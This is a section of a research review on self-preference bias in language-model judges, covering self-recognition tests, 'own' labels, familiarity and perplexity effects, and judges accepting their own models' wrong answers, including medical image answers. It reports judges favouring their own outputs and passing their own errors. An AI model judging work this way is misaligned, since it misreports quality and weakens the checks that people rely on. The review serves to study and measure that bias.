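Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. They asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write questions whose answers would show whether the respondent was the same model. One question asked for any person, object or concept and three of its unique attributes. It has no correct answer, but a model with information about its own habits could guess what it would have chosen. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose. After removing answers that named a model or a company, the researchers asked each model to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. Each model made more than 45,000 of these choices.

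When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would have scored about 50%, so GPT-3.5 could distinguish them but usually picked the wrong one. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers as their own, and the resulting order resembled public rankings of ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The pattern was much the same when the prompt asked which answer the model preferred.

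Some of the correct identifications came from obvious habits. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user, and Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. For answers of up to 100 words, Opus identified its own 82% of the time when they had an introductory remark, 75% when they had a refusal and 62% when they had neither. Llama 3 70B scored 80%, 88% and 67% respectively. Both models did better than chance without these cues, but they could have done so by picking the best answer, since Davidson and colleagues found that stronger models tended to prefer their own answers anyway.

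They conjecture that preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, leads it to treat "mine" and "best" as the same thing. Causation would then run the other way, and the model would label a text as its own because it rated the text highly. Panickssery and colleagues tested one version of this reversal by having judges compare summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries from the original ones. The judges slightly preferred the originals, so fine-tuning had not improved the writing. That doesn't rule out that a judge labels whatever text it likes as its own.

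### Ten newer models asked who wrote a text

In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, a mix of stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model then read all the texts and said whether it had written each one. In a separate task, it chose each text's author from a list of the ten models.

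Only a tenth of the texts were a model's own, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When asked to name the author, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and in it they often associated good writing with these leading families.

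A yes-or-no accuracy below the 90% baseline doesn't show that a model can't recognise its own text. Suppose a tenth of the texts are its own, and it says "yes" to 60% of those and to 30% of the rest. It can tell them apart to some extent, but it is right only 69% of the time. Accuracy depends heavily on how readily the model says "yes", which researchers can change without changing the texts. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports altering Llama-3.1-70B's internal activations while it judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 by people. At one extreme the model claimed nearly all the summaries and at the other almost none, with no difference between its own and the human ones.

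Naming the author of a text requires a model to know its own name as well as its own style. In one case GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as an invented name because, according to its training data, no such model had come out yet. Ignorance of their own names can't explain all the failures, since nine of the ten models correctly named their own family when asked who they were.

Bai and colleagues infer that recognition is not the main cause of self-preference. Their experiment supports this only indirectly because it did not measure preference, but it does make it unlikely that these models could reliably have identified an unlabelled answer as their own.

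### Why the tests disagree, and a second attempt at training

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) ran several kinds of test on the same models, using up to 21 models and 250 prompts that covered summaries, open conversation, safety questions and programming. The tests showed either one text or two, and presented them either as material from the user or as the model's own earlier replies. For single texts, the researchers gave equal weight to accuracy on the model's own texts and accuracy on others' texts, so a model that always says it didn't write the text scores 50%.

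Typical accuracy was higher for pairs than for single texts, but it also varied more. Much of this variation came from differences in ability between the models. The researchers measured ability by Elo score, a rating from a public site where people vote between pairs of answers. In the pairwise test with texts from the user, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which a model outscored its rival. It was almost perfect against much weaker models and below 50% against stronger ones. This agrees with Davidson and colleagues and helps explain why a study's result depends on which rivals it includes.

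Relative ability accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy. At equal Elo scores, the fitted accuracy was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and the whole confidence interval was above 50% for 17 of them. St. Amand and colleagues take this as a sign of real recognition. But Elo scores measure people's preferences, and a judge may prefer its own style more than people do. If it identifies the text it prefers as its own, it will be right more often than chance even against an equally rated rival. In the pairwise test, the rate at which models identified their own text and the rate at which they preferred it shared 61% to 89% of their variation, depending on the kind of text.

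They also repeated the training experiment with a more varied test, AlpacaEval, which is a set of 805 general instructions. After training three small models to recognise their own text, they had each model rank its own answers among those of several models. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

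In another version, training taught each model to identify another model's answers as its own. GPT-OSS 20B then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked a larger GPT-OSS model's answers 0.33 places higher. So the judges favoured the text they had learned to call their own rather than the text they had written.

This is better evidence for a causal link than the 2024 experiment because ranking several answers is unlike the training task. Spillover is still a possible explanation, since the effect was largest when the training resembled the judging task and was weak or inconsistent otherwise. The experiment shows that training a model to claim a text as its own can make it prefer that text, but not that judges without such training favour their own answers for this reason.

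Models may also react to their own text without being able to identify it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next token while reading their own answers and one another's. Each model was least uncertain on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-70B could report that someone else had supplied the opening of its answer, but this ability depended on a different internal mechanism from the one linked to its uncertainty. A model could therefore fail Bai and colleagues' tests and still process its own text differently.

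### Telling the judge who wrote a text

If a model scores a text higher because it classes the text as its own, a label saying the text is its own should have the same effect as recognition. Chae, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models had written none of the sentences, so a judge could not recognise its own phrasing. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model half the time, against 10% by chance.

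Without labels, some judges scored their own selections much higher than others' (Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.86), while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 lower. But most of the judges also liked Kimi's selections. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It was 0.003 without two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality they rated on two neighbouring scores. An average near zero can also result from judges leaning in opposite directions, and a further analysis did find large differences between judges.

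All ten judges gave selections higher scores when the selections were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as another model's. Chae and colleagues matched each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored about equally. They then presented each selection once as the judge's own and once as the work of another language model, without naming any model. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The real author made a difference of only 0.02 points, and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" selections.

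The researchers repeated the experiment with full-length research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so its effect depended on the quality being scored.

Lehr and colleagues changed the identity of the judge instead of the label on the text. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each. In the ChatGPT web interface, GPT-4o matched its own name with pleasant words and the rival's with unpleasant ones in 90% of cases against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, the figures were 51% and 53%. The difference probably came from the system prompt, the background instructions given to the model, which in the web version apparently begins by telling the model that it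 is ChatGPT.

Adding one line with that information brought the preference back to over 90%. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini or Claude, it favoured that name in more than 99% of cases. Just mentioning the name, as in "You are not ChatGPT", did not have the same effect. Instructions to be neutral reduced the bias only slightly.

The assigned identity also affected ratings of products. When the prompt called it ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot 4.77 out of 7 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When the prompt called it Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 for the GPT chatbot and 5.12 for the Gemini one. These experiments measured attitudes to names and products, not to the model's own answers, and they mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025.

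The results of both studies suggest that a judge can favour whatever the prompt presents as its own. Model names may have had so little effect in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues because a name identifies an answer as the judge's own only if the judge has the right information about which model it is, and many models lack it. The words "your own selection" don't require that information. These results don't establish that unlabelled text has the same effect, because a judge would first have to identify the text as its own.

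### Recognition when one model wrote every candidate

In within-model selection, the judge wrote every candidate. If it recognised them all with equal confidence and gave each the same credit for that, its ranking would not change. A prompt that tells the judge the candidates are its own would also leave the ranking unchanged if the judge credited them all equally. But when the judge accepts or rejects answers instead of ranking them, the same prompt could do harm by helping more wrong answers to pass.

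Recognition can lead a model to favour one of its own answers over another only if some seem more likely to be its own than others. This is possible because a model assigns a probability to having written a text, and that probability can differ between two texts it wrote. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may check a text against what it had intended to write, which is one way the probability could vary.

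The experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey on supplied openings shows how such a check can misclassify a model's own words. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model had written those words, but in reply to a request to describe haggis. When asked afterwards, it tended to report that the opening was not its own. The researchers then replaced the model's stored representation of the general request with that of the haggis request, and the model classified the opening as its own. Its classification depended on whether the words fitted the answer it was about to give.

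A judge that used a similar check on candidates would class its most common answer as most its own. If it instead claimed whichever answer it thought best as its own, as in the study by Davidson and colleagues, recognition would add nothing to its judgment of quality. The studies described here don't show which would happen, because they compared a model's texts with texts by others, and none tested which of two of its own texts a model would consider more its own. In the AIME problem described earlier, a check against the usual answer would have favoured the wrong answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 124 times. But the model gave a much higher score to the correct answer it had reached once, so on that problem any such preference was too weak to decide the result.

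## Familiar wording and habitual style as the source of the preference

A judge can favour its own text without identifying it. A model writes by picking words that it finds probable, so its own answers are usually predictable to it. If judges in general overrate predictable text, they will overrate their own answers and, to the same degree, equally predictable answers from other sources. On this account, a model's own text is only the most common example of familiar text, and self-recognition plays no part in the bias.

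### A preference for predictable text

Two papers from early 2024 found that language models favor likely text when they rate writing, before anyone used this preference to explain self-preference. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, compared with human scores, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated sentences to which they assigned high likelihood and underrated unlikely ones. It also notes that word order can change a sentence's likelihood without changing its meaning. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar preference for low-perplexity text in ratings of summaries and called it familiarity bias.

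Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri made the connection later that year in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two models. They measured self-preference by comparing how often a judge agreed with people who preferred the judge's own answer and how often it agreed with people who preferred the other one. For GPT-4, the rates were 94.5% and 42.5%. The difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

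They then calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair, grouped pairs with similar differences, and compared the choices of judges and people within each group. The human choices matter because predictable text may be better. A garbled answer, for example, has high perplexity, and readers also dislike it. Four of the six judges in this test (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B) leaned towards low-perplexity answers more than people did. Several Llama models did the same.

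Wataoka and colleagues separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, the four judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. The exceptions were dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, whose choices differed between the two groups. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own text because it is familiar to them.

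This evidence has a large gap, because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with by far the strongest bias. The Llama results don't fill this gap because Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' answers, so the researchers could test for a general preference for predictable text but not for self-preference. A preference for familiar text also doesn't always produce self-preference. Oasst-pythia-12B, one of the four judges, had lower perplexity on its own answers and favoured low-perplexity text, yet it slightly underrated its own answers compared with human judgements.

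### Three kinds of familiarity

In the paper's example of GPT-4's bias, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user, then gave a list. GPT-3.5 gave only a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Neither answer contained an obvious mistake. GPT-4 may have preferred its answer because the opening was predictable to it, or because it treats such disclaimers as good practice.

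An answer can be familiar because the judge assigns its words high probability, because its tone and layout resemble the judge's own, or because the judge would rate its claims as true. To separate these properties, suppose someone asks whether eating an apple every day will keep them healthy. The judge would rate as true the claim that apples are good for people but not enough on their own, and it usually writes cheerful answers with bullet points.

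| Answer | Perplexity | Judge's usual style? | Agrees with the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple a day keeps the doctor away." | Low | No | No |
| "Great question! • Apples supply all the calcium you need. • You can skip other food." | Medium | Yes | No |
| "nah m8, apples r fine but u gotta eat other stuff 2" | High | No | Yes |

A proverb can have low perplexity because it appeared many times in the judge's training data, even if the judge wouldn't write it or endorse it. A bulleted answer can open the way the judge's own answers do but make surprising claims. A text message can make the same point the judge would make, in words the judge would rarely use. A model's own answer usually combines familiar wording, style and content, which makes it hard to tell which of them the judge is responding to.

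The perplexity of a long answer is a very weak indicator of whether the judge agrees with it. Take a solution of 200 tokens with a perplexity of 1.50, in which the judge gives the final number a probability of 0.9. If that number is replaced with one the judge gives a probability of 0.01, the judge may disagree completely with the conclusion, but the perplexity rises only to 1.53 because it is averaged over all 200 tokens.

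Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, controlled for wording when they tested whether judges prefer English answers because English is more predictable to them. When asked what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible, the model answered that the action is "morally acceptable in itself", while the answer key had "apart from its effects, is morally permissible". The two mean the same, but the difference in wording would make the correct answer look surprising to the model. They therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite the key's answers in the model's usual phrasing, and they measured perplexity only on the words that carried the substance.

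For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained as a multilingual judge, preference correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4 when it compared English and Chinese answers, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Imperfect rephrasing may have made perplexity appear less important than it is, and the study concerns language rather than authorship. Still, it shows that an apparent preference for predictable text can have other causes.

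### What remains at similar perplexity

If perplexity explains self-preference, the bias should disappear when a judge's own outputs and other models' outputs are equally predictable. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this with judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria. On LiveCodeBench, each criterion was whether a program passed a particular test. On IFEval, it was whether a response followed an instruction that software can check, such as using no commas. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, people wrote the criteria, and a majority vote of five judges served as the reference.

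Their measure of self-preference is a ratio:

Ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed 19.9% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 3.3% for programs by unrelated models, a ratio of about 6. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is.

For each of nine open-weight judges, the researchers sorted the outputs of all twelve models into quarters by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. They also asked each judge which outputs it had written, and split the judge's own outputs by whether it said it had written them.

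| | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-perplexity quarter (95% interval) | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) |
| Own outputs that the judge said it had written | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Own outputs that the judge said it hadn't written | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

Only the lowest-perplexity quarter is informative, because the judges' own outputs rarely had high perplexity. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, for instance, the ratio was 17.63 with an interval from 0 to 44.

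On LiveCodeBench, self-preference persisted among predictable programs, where judges were 48% more likely to pass a failing program if it was their own. This suggests that perplexity is not the whole explanation, but it is not conclusive. The predictable programs were a quarter of all outputs and still varied in perplexity, so a judge's own programs may have been the most predictable among them.

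The HealthBench figure of 1.03 gives little support to the familiarity account, because there was almost no overall self-preference for perplexity to explain. Without any control for perplexity, the nine judges' ratios on HealthBench ranged from 0.71 to 1.16 and averaged about 1.0.

The judges' claims of authorship separated the LiveCodeBench results much more clearly. As with the correlation in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, this doesn't establish that recognition caused the bias. The LiveCodeBench ratio also differed with length. Across all twelve judges, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

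Comparisons within model families offer a different test because they can exclude the judge's own text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges and answers from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge saw anything it had written. They collected 9,312 verdicts on pairs of answers from different families. Each judge supported its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%.

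The judge also assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from its own family. In a regression that controlled for quality and length, answers from the judge's family had about 35% higher odds of being preferred. When the researchers also controlled for the difference in probability between the two answers, the increase fell to about 12%. The log-odds coefficient dropped by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

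Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. Shared training data, for instance, could make models in the same family write alike and value the same things. Coefficients can also shift between regressions of this kind for purely mathematical reasons. The researchers measured probability only on the first 400 characters of each answer. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning didn't predict the judges' choices, but it may have missed habits such as lists and hedging. The results still show that judges can favour familiar text when they have no text of their own to recognise.

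### Rewriting the answers in another style

Researchers can also change the style of the answers and see whether the bias shrinks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, did this with a measure called the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judges' win rate for the same answers

The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, whose combined votes stood in for the true quality of the answers. In a check on 100 requests, they agreed with human annotators on 74% of the verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's score is the difference between these two rates, −2.2 points.

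The DBG score is based on the assumption that the judge's bias adds to the difference in quality between the answers. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better that answer is, b is the bias, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. An unbiased judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). A bias of 0.4 therefore adds 10 points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only 1.5 points when the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3). This makes scores from different pairs of models hard to compare.

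The score also doesn't remove the random votes that Roytburg and colleagues identified in earlier studies. In the check with human annotators, the gold judges gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a win rate of 34% against the 70B model. An 8B judge that voted at random would therefore score +16 points, which may partly explain why small models have the highest scores.

For the style experiment, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in one style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges for this test. The score fell for each of the four judges for which the paper gives figures:

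| Judge | New style | DBG before | DBG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The reductions range from 30% to 61%, so a good part of the measured bias depended on how the models had written their answers. The rest may come from the answers' content. This experiment can't separate style from perplexity, because replacing a model's wording with DeepSeek's changes both. Rewriting might also have made the answers more equal in quality, which by itself would lower the score of a judge that votes nearly at random. To check that the meaning was preserved, the researchers compared numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting and found a large overlap. This comparison can show that the topic stayed the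 same, but it could miss a changed number or a lost qualification.

Training two models to write alike had a similar effect. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, the models scored 2.1% and 1.1% when judging each other's answers against their own. The developers' versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1% and 7.6%.

The story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording. Every model used the same sentences, and the researchers shuffled their order before each judgment. Nothing in the design made a judge's own selections easier to predict word by word, and the researchers didn't measure perplexity. They found almost no self-preference in their unlabelled test, and they argue that this counts against familiarity, because a judge should find its own characteristic selections the most familiar. The result does count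 against the idea that judges favour their usual choices of content, but it is compatible with a preference for familiar wording.

### Individual and shared taste

A model that favors model-written text might favor its own wording in particular, or it might favor a kind of text that all models favor, whichever model wrote it. In the second case, it would prefer its own answer to a person's, but it would favor other models' answers just as much.

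In a 2025 study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, to choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. The same five models had written the model descriptions, and they saw each pair in both orders. The models chose model-written product descriptions far more often than human judges did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to find out whether each model also preferred its own descriptions in particular.

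The results for each type of item form a table with five rows for the models that wrote the descriptions and five columns for the models that chose. Each cell contains the share of choices that went to the model's description instead of the human one. The analysis divides this share as follows:

share(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ · (1 if i = j) + error

Here μ is the overall average, a(i) is how much the models together favoured descriptions by model i, and b(j) is how strongly model j favoured model-written text in general. The own-model premium, γ, is the extra share when a model judges its own text. Because every model appears once in each role, γ is the average of the five cells on the diagonal minus the average of the other twenty. For products, these averages were 0.788 and 0.775, so the premium was 0.013.

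The premium was −0.010 for papers and 0.054 for films. Across all three it was 0.019, or about two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. To test whether this could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned the label "own" among the choosing models in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these arrangements gave a premium at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.14).

Żatuchin estimates that the design had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.034. A large individual preference is therefore unlikely in these models, but a small one is possible. The shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

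The reanalysis covers only models from 2024 and earlier. Żatuchin also declares a business interest as the owner of Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so whether one text can appeal to every model matters to the business. But others can check the calculation because the data came from the original researchers' public files, and the rebuilt shares matched the published value in all 75 cells.

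This result is closer to the family study by Awuni and colleagues than it first appears. Their 6.7-point advantage compares a family's own judge with judges that also favour their own families, which widens the gap. On average, a judge gave answers from its own family 55.1% of its support, compared with the 50% expected from a panel without favouritism. That 5.1-point difference is only slightly above the 4.2 points that Żatuchin gives as an upper bound for the own-model premium. The family study also compared models with each other, while Laurito and colleagues compared each model with a person. A judge may choose almost any model's text over a human's and still have only a mild preference among models.

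Żatuchin found a much larger premium, 0.148, in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from existing documents and one written by a model, and the researchers measured which passage each answer followed. This was the highest premium among the 24 possible ways of assigning the label "own" (p = 0.042), though passages by a model of the same family had almost as large an advantage. A model that writes a passage to answer a question puts its own beliefs into the text, so it will probably agree with the passage later. Such agreement could have less effect in the study by Laurito and colleagues, because the human and model descriptions presented the same facts. The larger premium may therefore reflect agreement with the content more than a preference for the wording.

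## Accepting one's own mistakes

A judge can also favour its own model's answers because it agrees with them. Without an answer key, checking an answer often means reworking at least part of the problem. If the judge is the model that wrote the answer, it may well go wrong at the same step, reach the same result and accept it. This can happen even if it doesn't recognise the text or prefer the wording. The result is own-error acceptance, which means that a judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own model produced it.

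### How often two attempts share a mistake

Suppose someone asks two models how many posts a straight 60-metre fence needs, with a post every 5 metres and one at each end. The answer is 13. A solver that forgets one end gets 12, and a solver that forgets both gets 11. In this invented example, the models answer as follows:

| Final answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 30% | 50% |
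| 12 (wrong) | 60% | 30% |
| 11 (wrong) | 10% | 20% |

Two runs of A are both wrong 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and give the same wrong answer 37% of the time (0.6² + 0.1²), so they agree in 76% of the cases where both are wrong. A run of A and a run of B are both wrong 35% of the time and give the same wrong answer 20% of the time, so they agree in 57% of such cases.

Suppose A judges answers by solving the problem again and accepting any answer that matches its new one. It accepts 53% of its own wrong answers (0.37/0.7) and 40% of B's (0.20/0.5). A accepts an answer of 12 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it, so its own errors pass more often only because it writes "12" more often than B does.

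Different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% for random picks among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then marked each model's answers using a judge model's own answers as the key. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted errors that both had made, and underrated stronger ones, because they gave no credit for correct answers to questions they had themselves got wrong.

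A single model can make the same mistake every time it answers a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't comparable with the 60% above, because it includes questions that Llama answered correctly and counts an error as shared only if Llama repeated it every time.

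Self-consistent errors were also harder for the model to detect when it judged its own answers. Tan and colleagues measured detection by the chance that the model scores a right answer higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, that chance was 0.67 when the wrong answers varied across samples and 0.53 when they were self-consistent.

Some mistakes are common to most models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan in which models had to identify the abnormal hemisphere. Three of four leading models answered "right" because the lesion was on the right of the picture. Radiologists view scans as if facing the patient, so the lesion was on the patient's left. The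 models repeated the error when asked again. When models share mistakes this often, a judge may accept other models' errors nearly as often as its own. Own-error acceptance is then small, even though the judge accepts most of the errors.

### Checking is more than solving again

A model can sometimes recognise that its answer is wrong even when it would give the same answer again. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding. They then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so if the model had judged its answers by repeating the process, it would have confirmed them all. A second attempt at the questions raised its accuracy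 from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers compare the model to a person who can't recall a fact but can recognise that a suggested answer is wrong.

The confidence Gemma had stated beforehand was a fairly good predictor of which of its own wrong answers it would accept. The probability it had assigned to the words predicted acceptance no better than chance, so familiar wording didn't explain which errors it accepted. Gemma also rejected wrong answers more reliably when it hadn't written them, but this comparison is a poor test of whether it accepts its own errors, because Gemma could answer most of those questions correctly.

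Another difficulty is that some models' errors are harder to spot than others'. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own mathematical solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low score on its own work may have had nothing to do with authorship.

### An audit of medical image questions

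Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allowed for such differences in *Verification Mirage*. They tested six open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on five datasets of questions about medical images. These included which organ a scan shows, how many lesions are visible and which disease is present. An automatic grader compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer, and an expert agreed with the grader on 98 of 100 answers.

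Each model first judged its own answers in a new conversation, without seeing the reference. On average, the judges accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong. But the judges might have been just as lenient with other models' answers, so in the main test all six models judged every wrong answer that any of them had given. This test covered 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions, for a total of 122,364 judgments. The prompt was the same throughout and didn't reveal which model had written the answer.

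A logistic regression then separated three reasons for accepting a wrong answer. Leaving out some technical detail, it has the form

log-odds of acceptance = judge + author + dataset + own · (1 if judge = author) + adjustments for questions

The judge term is high for a lenient judge, which accepts wrong answers from every model. The author term is high for a persuasive generator, whose wrong answers every judge accepts. The "own" term takes a separate value for each judge and measures the effect of a model judging its own errors, after accounting for the other terms. The last part allows for some questions being harder than others, both in general and for a particular judge.

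Suppose judge A accepts 90% of its own errors (odds of 9 to 1) and 67% of other models' errors (odds of 2 to 1). The ratio of these odds is 4.5. If the other judges also accept A's errors at 1.5 times their usual odds, then A's errors are more persuasive than most, which explains a factor of 1.5 in that ratio. The remaining factor of 3 is the own-model effect.

All six judges accepted their own errors more readily than the other terms could explain. The table gives the odds ratios and the results of a smaller follow-up study.

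| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | Preference for own wrong answers (points) | Preference for own right answers (points) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06 to 2.62) | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 (3.3 to 24.5) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11 to 2.67) | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 (−21.1 to 6.9) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81 to 3.58) | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 (−12.7 to 14.3) |
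| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63 to 5.25) | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 (3.5 to 16.6) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68 to 6.19) | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 (11.3 to 40.7) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37 to 9.87) | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 (−14.4 to 12.4) |

To translate the odds ratios into rates, suppose a judge accepts another model's wrong answer to a question 60% of the time. It would accept its own wrong answer 78% of the time with an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% of the time with an odds ratio of 8.53.

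The regression may not fully correct for difficulty. A judge's own errors all come from questions it failed, while other models' errors include some from questions the judge can answer, and those are easier to reject. Adjusting for each judge and question reduces this problem, and the average of 4.4 wrong answers per question helps by allowing many comparisons on the same question. But such adjustments usually remove only part of the difference in difficulty. The models are also small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, and could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the odds ratios may not apply to much stronger judges.

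### Is the preference stronger for wrong answers?

A model that favored all its own answers would also accept its own errors more often. To test this, Jin and colleagues' follow-up study had the six models judge 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong, with equal numbers from every model and dataset. The study compared how often each model accepted its own answers with how often it accepted other models' answers.

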